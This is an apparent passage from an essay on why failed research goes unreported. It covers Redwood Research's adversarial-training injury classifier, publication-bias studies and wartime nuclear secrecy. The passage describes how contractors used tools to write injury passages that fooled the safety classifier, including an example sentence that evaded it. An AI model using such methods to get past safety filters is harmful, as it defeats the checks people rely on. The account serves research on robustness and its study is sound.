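Publishing a complete list of failed attacks would be riskier while the December weaknesses remain secret, because an attacker could look at which widely used systems were missing from it. The companies could avoid this by giving the full list to a body such as CIRG and publishing only the entries for post-quantum systems, which they have already said are unaffected.

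## Failed projects with no secrecy rule: Redwood Research and others

Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began work in 2021. It had no known rule against publishing, and its early research posed little obvious hazard, but it still reported its failures unevenly. It explained in detail why its first project fell short but left much of what it learned from a later one unpublished for about three years.

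### The injury classifier

Redwood's first project tried to make an AI system so reliable that nobody could catch it making a particular mistake. Paul Christiano, who had led the early research on RLHF, proposed the project. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) explains that a single action by a powerful AI system could one day be catastrophic, so a low average error rate would not be good enough.

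The team used fan fiction as a harmless stand-in. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. A second model, the classifier, scored how likely the new sentence was to describe an injury, and the system threw away anything that scored above about 0.2 percent, a very cautious threshold. The classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, but human raters liked the filtered stories almost as much as the unfiltered ones.

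Adversarial training means searching for inputs that a model gets wrong and training it on them. The team did this in three rounds. Contractors first wrote passages that described an injury but got a low score. GPT-3 then paraphrased those passages. In the last round, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The three rounds produced about 19,000 labelled training examples.

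| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in a random test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Doubling the time it takes to fool the classifier is real progress, but Redwood had hoped that nobody could fool it. The random test showed no improvement, but it could hardly have shown one, since even a perfect classifier would only have cut the misses from two to none.

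### How Redwood corrected its first account

Redwood announced the results in an upbeat blog post in May 2022. One reader congratulated the team on cutting failures by three orders of magnitude. The filter had cut the rate of injuries from about 2.5 percent to a few thousandths of a percent, but the cautious threshold had achieved this before any adversarial training. Another reader pointed out that adversarial training had only doubled the effort needed to find a failure, and asked whether the project had worked.

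On 17 September Daniel Ziegler, the paper's lead author, published a correction, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. He wrote that the team "fell well short" of its target and that the tone of the first post had been too positive. Redwood added a notice to that post saying so.

Ziegler also reported two things the team discovered after finishing the paper. First, the classifier had barely learned from the adversarial examples. At an ordinary cut-off of 50 percent, it passed more than 99 percent of a fresh set of tool-assisted examples, most of which described injuries. Second, a colleague had needed only about 40 minutes with the tool to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, but which the classifier gave only a 0.10 percent chance of describing an injury.

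He then explained what he thought had gone wrong.

| Problem | What Redwood would change |
|---|---|
| Contractors had instructions to get the lowest score they could, so they wrote borderline cases | Reward them for the most blatant injuries that get through |
| The team updated the classifier only once during the last round, so contractors kept reusing the same tricks | Retrain after every small batch of examples |
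| The classifier could fail just by misunderstanding a passage, which a bigger model would do less often | Choose a task where only a capable model could do the harm |

A reader told only that a competent team had tried adversarial training and failed might have written off the method. Ziegler concluded more narrowly that nobody should expect robustness in a hard setting while making lots of mistakes. He did not think the project had demonstrated a negative result, because the team's poor choices could explain the outcome. MIRI's leaders also suspected poor execution in their own work, but outsiders had no details to judge whether they were right.

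Because Redwood published the exploding-eyes sentence, a reader could try it on GPT-3. The model missed the injury when asked about it directly but found it when told to work through the text step by step. Redwood replied that this was unsurprising because its colleague had written the sentence to fool one particular classifier.

Six months after the correction, anonymous critics quoted it in a long assessment of Redwood and argued that the failure was predictable, because researchers had spent almost a decade failing to defend image classifiers against similar attacks. Redwood's chief executive answered that the team had reviewed that research and consulted experts before starting the project. Several researchers admired the correction, though, and one later wrote that Redwood had not made a similar error since.

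Buck Shlegeris, one of Redwood's leaders, discussed the episode with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (2026). He recalled feeling "a lot of pressure at the time to project strength", partly because Redwood was competing with Anthropic for staff. He now thinks the project went surprisingly badly. He wishes Redwood had started with a month-long project and published sooner, with a lower bar for success. A researcher involved in Anthropic's later work on classifiers told him that Redwood's paper had had little or no influence on that work.

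So concern for reputation distorted the first account, even though Redwood had no safety reason to hide anything. Without a secrecy rule, the critics could see enough of the results to object, and Redwood could correct itself in four months.

### The interpretability research Redwood did not publish

In late 2021 Redwood decided that the classifier project had gone well, which Shlegeris later considered a little premature, and began a second line of research, in interpretability. That work included causal scrubbing, a method for scoring how well an explanation accounts for what a model does. The team applied it to explanations that researchers had proposed over the years and found the scores unimpressive.

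Greenblatt studied how a very small language model decides whether the next word is "is" or "was". He chose this behaviour because it made up a relatively large part of the model's prediction error, whereas most interpretability researchers chose behaviour they expected to be able to explain. He broke the model's calculation into a sum, starting with the effect of each word alone and then adding terms for more complicated interactions.

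He found many small rules, such as one that gave slightly more weight to capitalised words, along with corrections to those rules and further corrections. He saw no easy way to write them all down, or to reproduce the model's statistics without training another model.

He concluded that an experiment can correctly identify one mechanism behind a behaviour and still leave most of the behaviour unexplained. Readers of interpretability papers should therefore ask what fraction of the effect the mechanism explains. Greenblatt cautioned that results from models this small may not fully carry over to larger ones. He and Shlegeris later agreed that Redwood should probably not have done interpretability at all.

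Redwood never published most of this work. Shlegeris found a good deal of it interesting and said it "just has never come out", which sounds more like neglect than a decision. The critics had noticed in 2023 that much of Redwood's research was unpublished. They thought Redwood mainly wanted to save time, since much of the research was only meant to guide its next steps, and that some of the unpublished work was weak. As far as they knew, Redwood was not withholding research for fear of advancing AI capabilities.

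Redwood also had little financial reason to write for outsiders. Its main funder, Open Philanthropy, had close ties to its staff and, according to the critics, already knew its plans and current thinking. The critics estimated that writing up a project takes 10 to 20 percent of the time spent on it. For a six-month project, that is about one researcher-month.

The podcast brought Greenblatt's failure up to the third level of disclosure, but by then he could no longer remember all the rules he had found. A conversation also gives other researchers little to check.

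### Two startups that wrote their own obituaries

Researchers whose projects fail inside an organisation usually go straight on to the next project, while founders of failed startups have a natural moment to look back and often less to lose by doing so.

Søren Elverlin's company, AISafety.com, used GPT-3 to automate office work and hoped to get data for alignment research from it. Elverlin had noticed that GPT-3 followed procedures even when common sense called for an exception. For example, if a customer needed a delivery slightly sooner than the rules allowed and the order was very profitable, a human employee would bend the rules, but GPT-3 would not. He suspected that language models could not reason strategically, which would have affected estimates of when they might become dangerous. Tests with GPT-4 suggested that GPT-3 had simply not been capable enough.

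By April 2023, after 18 months, Elverlin's main customer had chosen its own internal project, Microsoft was preparing to compete, and the research idea looked wrong. His *Retrospective* covers all three. It also reports that he put in about $55,000 of his own money, took no salary, and received $50,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund after an application that put the chance of failure at 60 percent. He published two pieces of the software. He withheld the customer's name at the customer's request, but readers lose very little by not knowing it.

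Elverlin kept his company as quiet as he could because he did not want to speed up AI, and this made it much harder to raise money and find customers. Since he had imposed the secrecy himself, he could drop it when the company failed. At Conjecture, he would have needed the consent of every project member and the approval of outside reviewers.

Coordinal Research closed in early 2026 after trying to build a platform that would run AI safety experiments automatically from a researcher's written request. Its founder published a long post-mortem covering $125,000 of investment, two separations from co-founders, a rejected request for $1 million, and a demonstration in which a friend could not work out how to use the product. The founder withheld most of the reasons for the separations and showed the text to both former co-founders before publishing it. The post-mortem also mentions an unsuccessful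 work trial at METR, which is uncomfortable to disclose to possible employers.

The technical work went better than the business. In one month and for about $30,000, the founder raised the system's average score on RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research engineering, from 0.547 to 1.624. But the founder rarely thought anything was ready to show people, and regretted not producing these results six to ten months earlier. This perfectionism delayed the work about as long as Google DeepMind's embargo would have. By the time of the post-mortem, newer models had matched or beaten the results, so there was little point in taking them further.

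These two accounts are good evidence of what a founder can disclose, but we can't tell from them how often founders do so. Measuring that would require a full list of projects, including the ones nobody wrote about.

### A field where the full list exists

The survey experiments that Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits tracked come with such a list. TESS, the grant programme that funded the experiments, accepted about 23 percent of proposals from 2010 onwards and required samples large enough to give a clear answer. A null result was therefore unlikely to mean that the study was badly designed or too small.

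*Publication bias in the social sciences* examined the 249 studies that TESS ran from 2002 to 2012. The researchers searched for papers based on each study, then wrote to the scientists behind more than 100 studies for which they had found none. They were able to classify 221 studies by result and by what became of them. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

| Result | Studies | Never written up | Published | Published, out of those written up |
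|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 48 | 31 | 10 | 59% |
| Mixed | 82 | 10 | 40 | 56% |
| Strong | 91 | 4 | 56 | 64% |

Authors were less likely to write up null results, even after the researchers allowed for publication records, disciplines and study dates. Once they had written a paper, its chance of publication hardly depended on the result, so journals were not the main obstacle, although some authors had given up on null results because they expected a rejection.

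The rate could be higher or lower in AI safety. Anyone can post a short account on a forum, which takes much less work than writing a journal article. But many safety projects end before they produce a clear result, while a failed survey experiment is at least a finished study with one.

The rate can also change. In *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2025) followed later TESS projects and found that researchers still left null results unwritten, but much less often than in the previous decade. The improvement coincided with a movement for more open science, though the timing doesn't prove that the movement caused it. If habits can change this much in one field, missing reports are not inevitable.

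### Newer evidence from machine learning

Machine learning has no equivalent of the TESS list, so researchers have to use published papers to infer which results went unpublished. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites McGreivy and Hakim's review of 82 papers that used machine learning to solve equations about fluids. In 93 percent of the papers, the researchers claimed to beat standard numerical methods, but 79 percent of those claims rested on comparisons with weak versions of those methods. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that researchers almost never publish when machine learning performs worse.

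The same paper cites a comparison from psychology between ordinary papers and registered reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the results. Scheel and colleagues found positive results in 96 percent of 152 ordinary papers but only 44 percent of 71 registered reports. If 44 percent is the true rate and researchers publish every positive result, about 54 of every 56 negative results would have to go unpublished for ordinary papers to reach 96 percent. The real share is probably smaller, because registered reports may test riskier ideas and some researchers rework their analysis until a negative result turns positive.

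A failed project can also be recorded as a success. *Position* (2024), which argues for publishing more negative results in machine learning, counts a result as positive if a new method predicts significantly better than existing ones. Redwood's classifier arguably met that test, because it resisted attacks better than the version without adversarial training. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted Redwood's paper. The project had failed by Redwood's own, much higher standard, but readers learned that mainly from the blog post.

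*A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) reasonably argues that most researchers have more disappointing ideas than good ones, and that publishing them all would be impossible and dull. It suggests including failed methods in large comparisons of many methods. To show what can happen otherwise, it describes ten teams trying the same idea. Two get good results by chance and publish them, while the eight that find nothing don't publish. The example is hypothetical because, as the paper notes, unpublished cases are very hard to cite.

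### What secrecy adds

Researchers leave many failures unwritten even without a secrecy rule, so such a rule may prevent fewer reports than it seems to. Suppose 100 projects fail at an organisation that publishes none of its failures. If its researchers would have left 65 unwritten anyway, as in the early TESS studies, secrecy accounts for at most 35 of the missing reports, and that limit rises to 80 if they would have left only 20 unwritten.

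Secrecy does remove the chance to write about a failure later. Greenblatt could discuss his failed research after three years without asking permission, because only lack of time or interest had ever stopped him. A former Conjecture employee in the same position might have to find out whether anyone still had the authority to give permission. Losing this chance may not matter much on average, because most people who put off a report never return to it. It matters most when a later discovery makes an old failure interesting again.

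A secrecy rule also gives people a respectable reason not to write up their work. When critics complained in 2023 that Redwood had published too little, its chief executive agreed and blamed the organisation's structure and management. At an organisation with nondisclosure by default, he could have cited the policy instead. Under such a policy, a researcher who dislikes writing up failures can also sincerely believe that they are being careful, and colleagues are unlikely to tell them otherwise.

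Nobody seems to have measured how large these effects are in AI safety. Comparing the share of failures that secretive and open organisations report would require a list of the projects each one started. Open organisations rarely keep one, and secretive ones may not admit that a project existed. The two groups also do different kinds of research. MIRI was looking for a new foundation for AI while Redwood was testing a classifier, so a difference in their reporting might have nothing to do with secrecy. Comparing one organisation before and after it adopts a secrecy rule can have the same problem. MIRI, for example, changed its research and its rules at almost the same time.

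Grantmakers are in the best position to try, because they know which projects they paid for. A fund could take every safety grant it made five years ago, ask what became of each project, and compare those that had restrictions on publishing with those that did not. It would need to promise confidentiality to get honest answers from secretive groups, and it would still miss research that AI companies fund themselves.

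## Nuclear physics from 1940: papers withheld but kept on record

In 1940, American physicists judged some of their research too dangerous to publish. They withheld results for about five years, but they kept a dated record and published much of it after the war. Historians can now check that judgement, because the withheld papers, many of the physicists' letters and hundreds of German reports from the same years are open. When an AI safety group makes a similar judgement, outsiders usually can't check it, because the research is still secret.

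### Szilard's campaign

In nuclear fission, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases energy. If each split releases enough new neutrons, these can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany to escape the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. When he heard in January 1939 that fission had been discovered, he wanted physicists in America, Britain and France to keep quiet about any neutrons it released, in case Germany used the knowledge to build a bomb.

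Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, responded "Nuts!" Szilard's *America 1938 through November 1940*, a set of drafts for a memoir, describes the argument that followed. Fermi thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps ten percent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

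By March, Columbia physicists and Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had both found that fission releases neutrons. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, the Columbia group sent its papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, but asked it to delay printing them. Szilard and his friends then cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would submit papers as usual, which would prove who had discovered what. Journals would hold the papers until publication was safe, and cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange them privately.

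Joliot refused to join the pact. He disliked secrecy on principle, and his team doubted that everyone would comply. If rivals published first, the team might lose the money it needed for work on nuclear power. It also expected copies of withheld papers to reach Germany anyway as they passed between four countries. A mistaken American press report contributed to the refusal by making it seem that the main result was already public.

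Columbia then published too. George Pegram, head of the physics department, later told Szilard that it had done so partly because Rabi had reported that a physicist in Illinois already knew the results. Szilard himself had told that physicist in confidence, and the physicist had kept his promise of secrecy.

The plan failed because one team, the French, refused to take part. In April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

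### Breit's committee

The war soon stopped physicists in Britain, France and Germany from publishing, but Americans continued. In February 1940 Szilard sent the *Physical Review* a paper arguing that a reactor made of uranium and graphite would probably work, and asked the editor not to print it yet. He explains in *Reminiscences* that he also used the paper to put pressure on the US government, which was doing little about fission. He would publish it unless officials asked him not to and took some action.

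In May Louis Turner, a Princeton physicist, sent Szilard a paper in which he predicted that a reactor would produce a new element that could itself undergo fission. He had described the easiest route to a bomb, using the element later named plutonium, but thought the idea too speculative to do harm. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a paper from Berkeley that showed the first step of the process. Its authors had not seen the connection with bombs.

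Protests over that paper helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, win support for a review system. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official history that the US government released in August 1945, describes a voluntary system in which editors sent doubtful papers to Breit, who usually circulated them to five other scientists and then told the editors whether to publish. Breit's group let harmless papers through, and he told editors that he expected to publish the others eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

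### Did withholding the graphite result matter?

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so that they split more uranium, and that absorbs very few neutrons itself. Heavy water works well but was scarce. Industry already made graphite, a form of carbon, by the ton, so it was important to know how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. Physicists express this as a cross section, given here in millibarns, and a larger number means more absorption.

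In April 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured a very low value for carbon's neutron absorption. When Szilard suggested keeping it secret, Fermi "really lost his temper", but Pegram sided with Szilard and Fermi gave way.

Nine months later Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested graphite in Heidelberg. They measured how far neutrons typically spread through it, a distance called the diffusion length, $L$, and calculated the absorption cross section from

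$$\sigma_a = \frac{1}{3N^2\sigma_s L^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of atoms per unit volume and $\sigma_s$ measures how readily carbon scatters neutrons without absorbing them. Bothe assumed a value of $\sigma_s$ that was about a fifth too low, which made absorption look too high. The figures below come from *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024).

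| Measurement | Absorption, millibarns |
|---|---|
| Anderson and Fermi, 1940, carbon | 3.0 |
| Bothe and Jensen, 1941, graphite sample | 9.2 |
| Bothe and Jensen, 1941, estimate for pure carbon | 7.5 |
| American repeat, 1942, carbon | 4.9 |
| Modern value, carbon | 3.15 |

A German theorist had calculated that a reactor could not work if carbon's neutron absorption cross section was above 7.8 millibarns. Bothe concluded that even the best carbon that industry could make was hardly usable. His estimate for pure carbon was too high, mainly because his graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. He had tried to allow for impurities by burning some graphite and measuring the ash, but much of the boron escaped during burning. Fermi's team ran into the same problem in the same month. According to Park and colleagues, Fermi's low figure of 1940 was probably a lucky result of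 a flawed method.

Historians disagree about how much the American secrecy mattered. Weart thought in 1976 that publishing Fermi's value might have changed the course of the war, because the Germans abandoned carbon and never obtained enough heavy water. Reed (2020), in *Piles of piles*, also blames Bothe's error for the German choice. But Walker, in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, found that another physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had reported the boron in the graphite to the German army's weapons office. The office took this into account and chose heavy water because pure graphite would cost too much. In Walker's account, Bothe became a scapegoat after the war, when Werner Heisenberg blamed his measurement for delaying the project.

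Park and colleagues go further, arguing that German graphite really was unsuitable. The Americans succeeded with graphite because they found exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania, and before that they had seriously considered other moderators. *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (2023) argues that the Germans did not have to give up carbon. It cites a later analysis that found a larger pile would have worked even with Bothe's figure, and estimates that the decision delayed the project by two years. Park and colleagues consider such a pile impractical.

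The newer evidence weakens Weart's claim. Hanle reported the boron in April 1941, and the army still chose heavy water. Fermi's figure might have led the Germans to look for impurities almost a year sooner, but they would still have lacked better coke. Withholding the figure therefore probably achieved less than Szilard hoped. He could not have known that in 1940, and the danger he feared was real.

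Secrecy also had drawbacks. British physicists, following French colleagues who had escaped to England, thought carbon was an unlikely moderator, and Weart believes the American result could have changed their minds too. Ball (2004), in *Out in the open*, argues that Soviet scientists worked out from the sudden halt in American fission papers that the Americans were building a bomb. According to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, some former members of the American bomb project argued after the war that secrecy could only slightly delay another country and would do serious harm.

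Early in 1940 the German weapons office ordered scientists to keep results secret even within the uranium project, and it decided who could see which reports. Bothe's report on graphite was a negative result with a mistake in it. Hanle found the mistake within three months, but Bothe apparently never learned of this directly. The damage was limited because the officials who made the decision did see the correction. Conjecture's barriers between secret projects could also have kept researchers from learning of corrections to their own work.

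### How the record survived

The discovery of plutonium shows how the American system preserved a withheld result. The *Physical Review* received the first paper, *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium* (Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues, 1946), on 28 January 1941. The team suspected that it had made a new element by bombarding uranium, and a second paper confirmed this in March. The journal printed both in April 1946, with the date of receipt and a footnote explaining that the authors had voluntarily withheld them until the end of the war. Glenn Seaborg and Edwin McMillan shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 1951.

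John Tate, the journal's editor, started the release himself, according to *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024), which draws on his correspondence. In March 1946, after consulting the authors, who were all in favour, he sent 18 withheld letters and articles for publication. He gave Edward Condon, president of the American Physical Society, a chance to stop him. Condon replied that further delay "would do actual harm" to research, but suggested asking Richard Tolman, who had led the bomb project's declassification committee. Tolman said Tate had no legal duty to consult anybody, but that it would be prudent to do so. Tate judged that the short letters added nothing to what the official history had already revealed.

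Tate withheld Szilard's reactor paper from publication, as Szilard had asked, and acknowledged it with a printed receipt (Tate, 1940). The paper became an internal government report, which officials declassified after the war.

The German reports survived because an American intelligence mission seized them. Park and colleagues used the diffusion length Bothe recorded and modern cross sections to calculate that his graphite had an absorption cross section of 7.68 millibarns. When they simulated graphite containing the impurities Hanle had reported, they got 7.72. More than 80 years after the experiment failed, outsiders could explain most of what had gone wrong because they had the evidence, which is the fourth level of disclosure.

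Withholding a result and failing to record it are therefore separate choices. The physicists withheld their papers but kept them on record. Conjecture's rules restricted the release of secret projects and also discouraged written records of them. Redwood had no known secrecy rule, yet by the time Ryan Greenblatt discussed his interpretability research in public, he had forgotten some of what he found.

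### How far the comparison holds

The physicists had a specific danger in mind, a German bomb, and a specific condition for releasing the papers, the end of the war. Even so, release was not certain in 1945, when Smyth only hoped that the papers could appear "at least in part". The plutonium papers came out about seven months after the fighting stopped. Fear of capabilities spillover has no comparable end point, so an AI safety group that withholds results would have to set a date for reconsidering its decision.

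Breit's field was also unusually easy to cover. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through Tate's office, whereas an AI researcher can post a paper online without asking an editor. By mid-1940 most American physicists expected war and feared the same enemy. AI companies compete with one another and answer to no common authority on what to publish. Their position is closer to that of physicists in 1939, when Joliot's team would not risk letting a rival publish first.

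The biggest difference from failed AI safety research is that the withheld American papers mostly reported successes. The physicists had already written them and wanted the credit, so they valued a promise to print the original date. Few people care about being first to report a failure. The system also preserved only written papers, and physicists never wrote up most of the null results from the early survey experiments.

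Szilard told a government adviser that physicists who had not yet made a name for themselves should be compensated for giving up publishing, and suggested adding to their salaries. An AI company could similarly compensate its researchers by counting internal failure reports toward promotion.

### Could AI companies do something similar?

One option is a sealed deposit. When a project ended, its team would write a report and give it to an outside archive, which would publish it on a fixed date unless a reviewer identified a specific danger. The company could immediately publish a cryptographic hash of the report, a short code calculated from the file that would change if anyone altered the text. The hash would prove that the report existed without revealing its contents.

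A hash alone does not preserve a report, because the company could still delete the file. Tate could publish the plutonium papers because he had them in his office. If an archive had held reports on Conjecture's secret projects, it could release them now, even though the company has closed. But such an archive would attract thieves, so it would be a poor place for the few extremely dangerous findings.

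Delay would reduce the benefit, as it does with a company embargo. If the nine researcher-months saved in the earlier illustrative calculation were spread evenly over five years, a report sealed for three years would still save 3.6 researcher-months. If the other groups would all have started within two years, the sealed report would save nothing. In such a fast-moving field, a team should announce immediately that the project existed and failed, and seal only the explanation and the evidence. MIRI made such an announcement in 2020. If it had also deposited a technical report sealed for five years, outsiders might have been able to read it by now.

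Confidential sharing between companies is closer to Szilard's plan for exchanging manuscripts. The March 2025 agreement that the Frontier Model Forum drafted for four AI companies already offers a channel for this, though apparently not for safety methods. *On closed-door AI safety research* notes that the agreement covers worrying capabilities, such as models acting autonomously, but that its binding force is unclear. A company might report a failed safeguard as a vulnerability if its products still relied on it, but it would have no obvious reason to report an abandoned theory.

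The Forum could add an exchange of failed methods, open only to companies that contributed. Szilard made a similar argument about Joliot in 1939, when he said that if Columbia kept its results private, the French would eventually have to cooperate to see them. If four companies each contributed ten failed methods, each would learn of up to 30 others. However, universities, nonprofits and new companies would learn nothing, and when a failed method is harmless to share, the only reason to exclude them is commercial.

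Breit's reviewers saw papers from many laboratories and could apply one standard to all of them, whereas Anthropic's outside reviewers comment on one company's documents. An auditor with access to several companies' unpublished safety research could notice that three of them had failed in the same way and say so publicly without naming them, if each company agreed to this in its nondisclosure agreement. The auditor could also refuse to certify a company that left no written record of its abandoned projects.

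*On closed-door AI safety research* also suggests that a law could require companies to publish some safety research, perhaps chosen by independent experts, and that governments could offer tax breaks to make publishing less costly. In its example, the tax break would go to research that demonstrably improves results on independent safety tests, so a company that published a failed method would not receive it.
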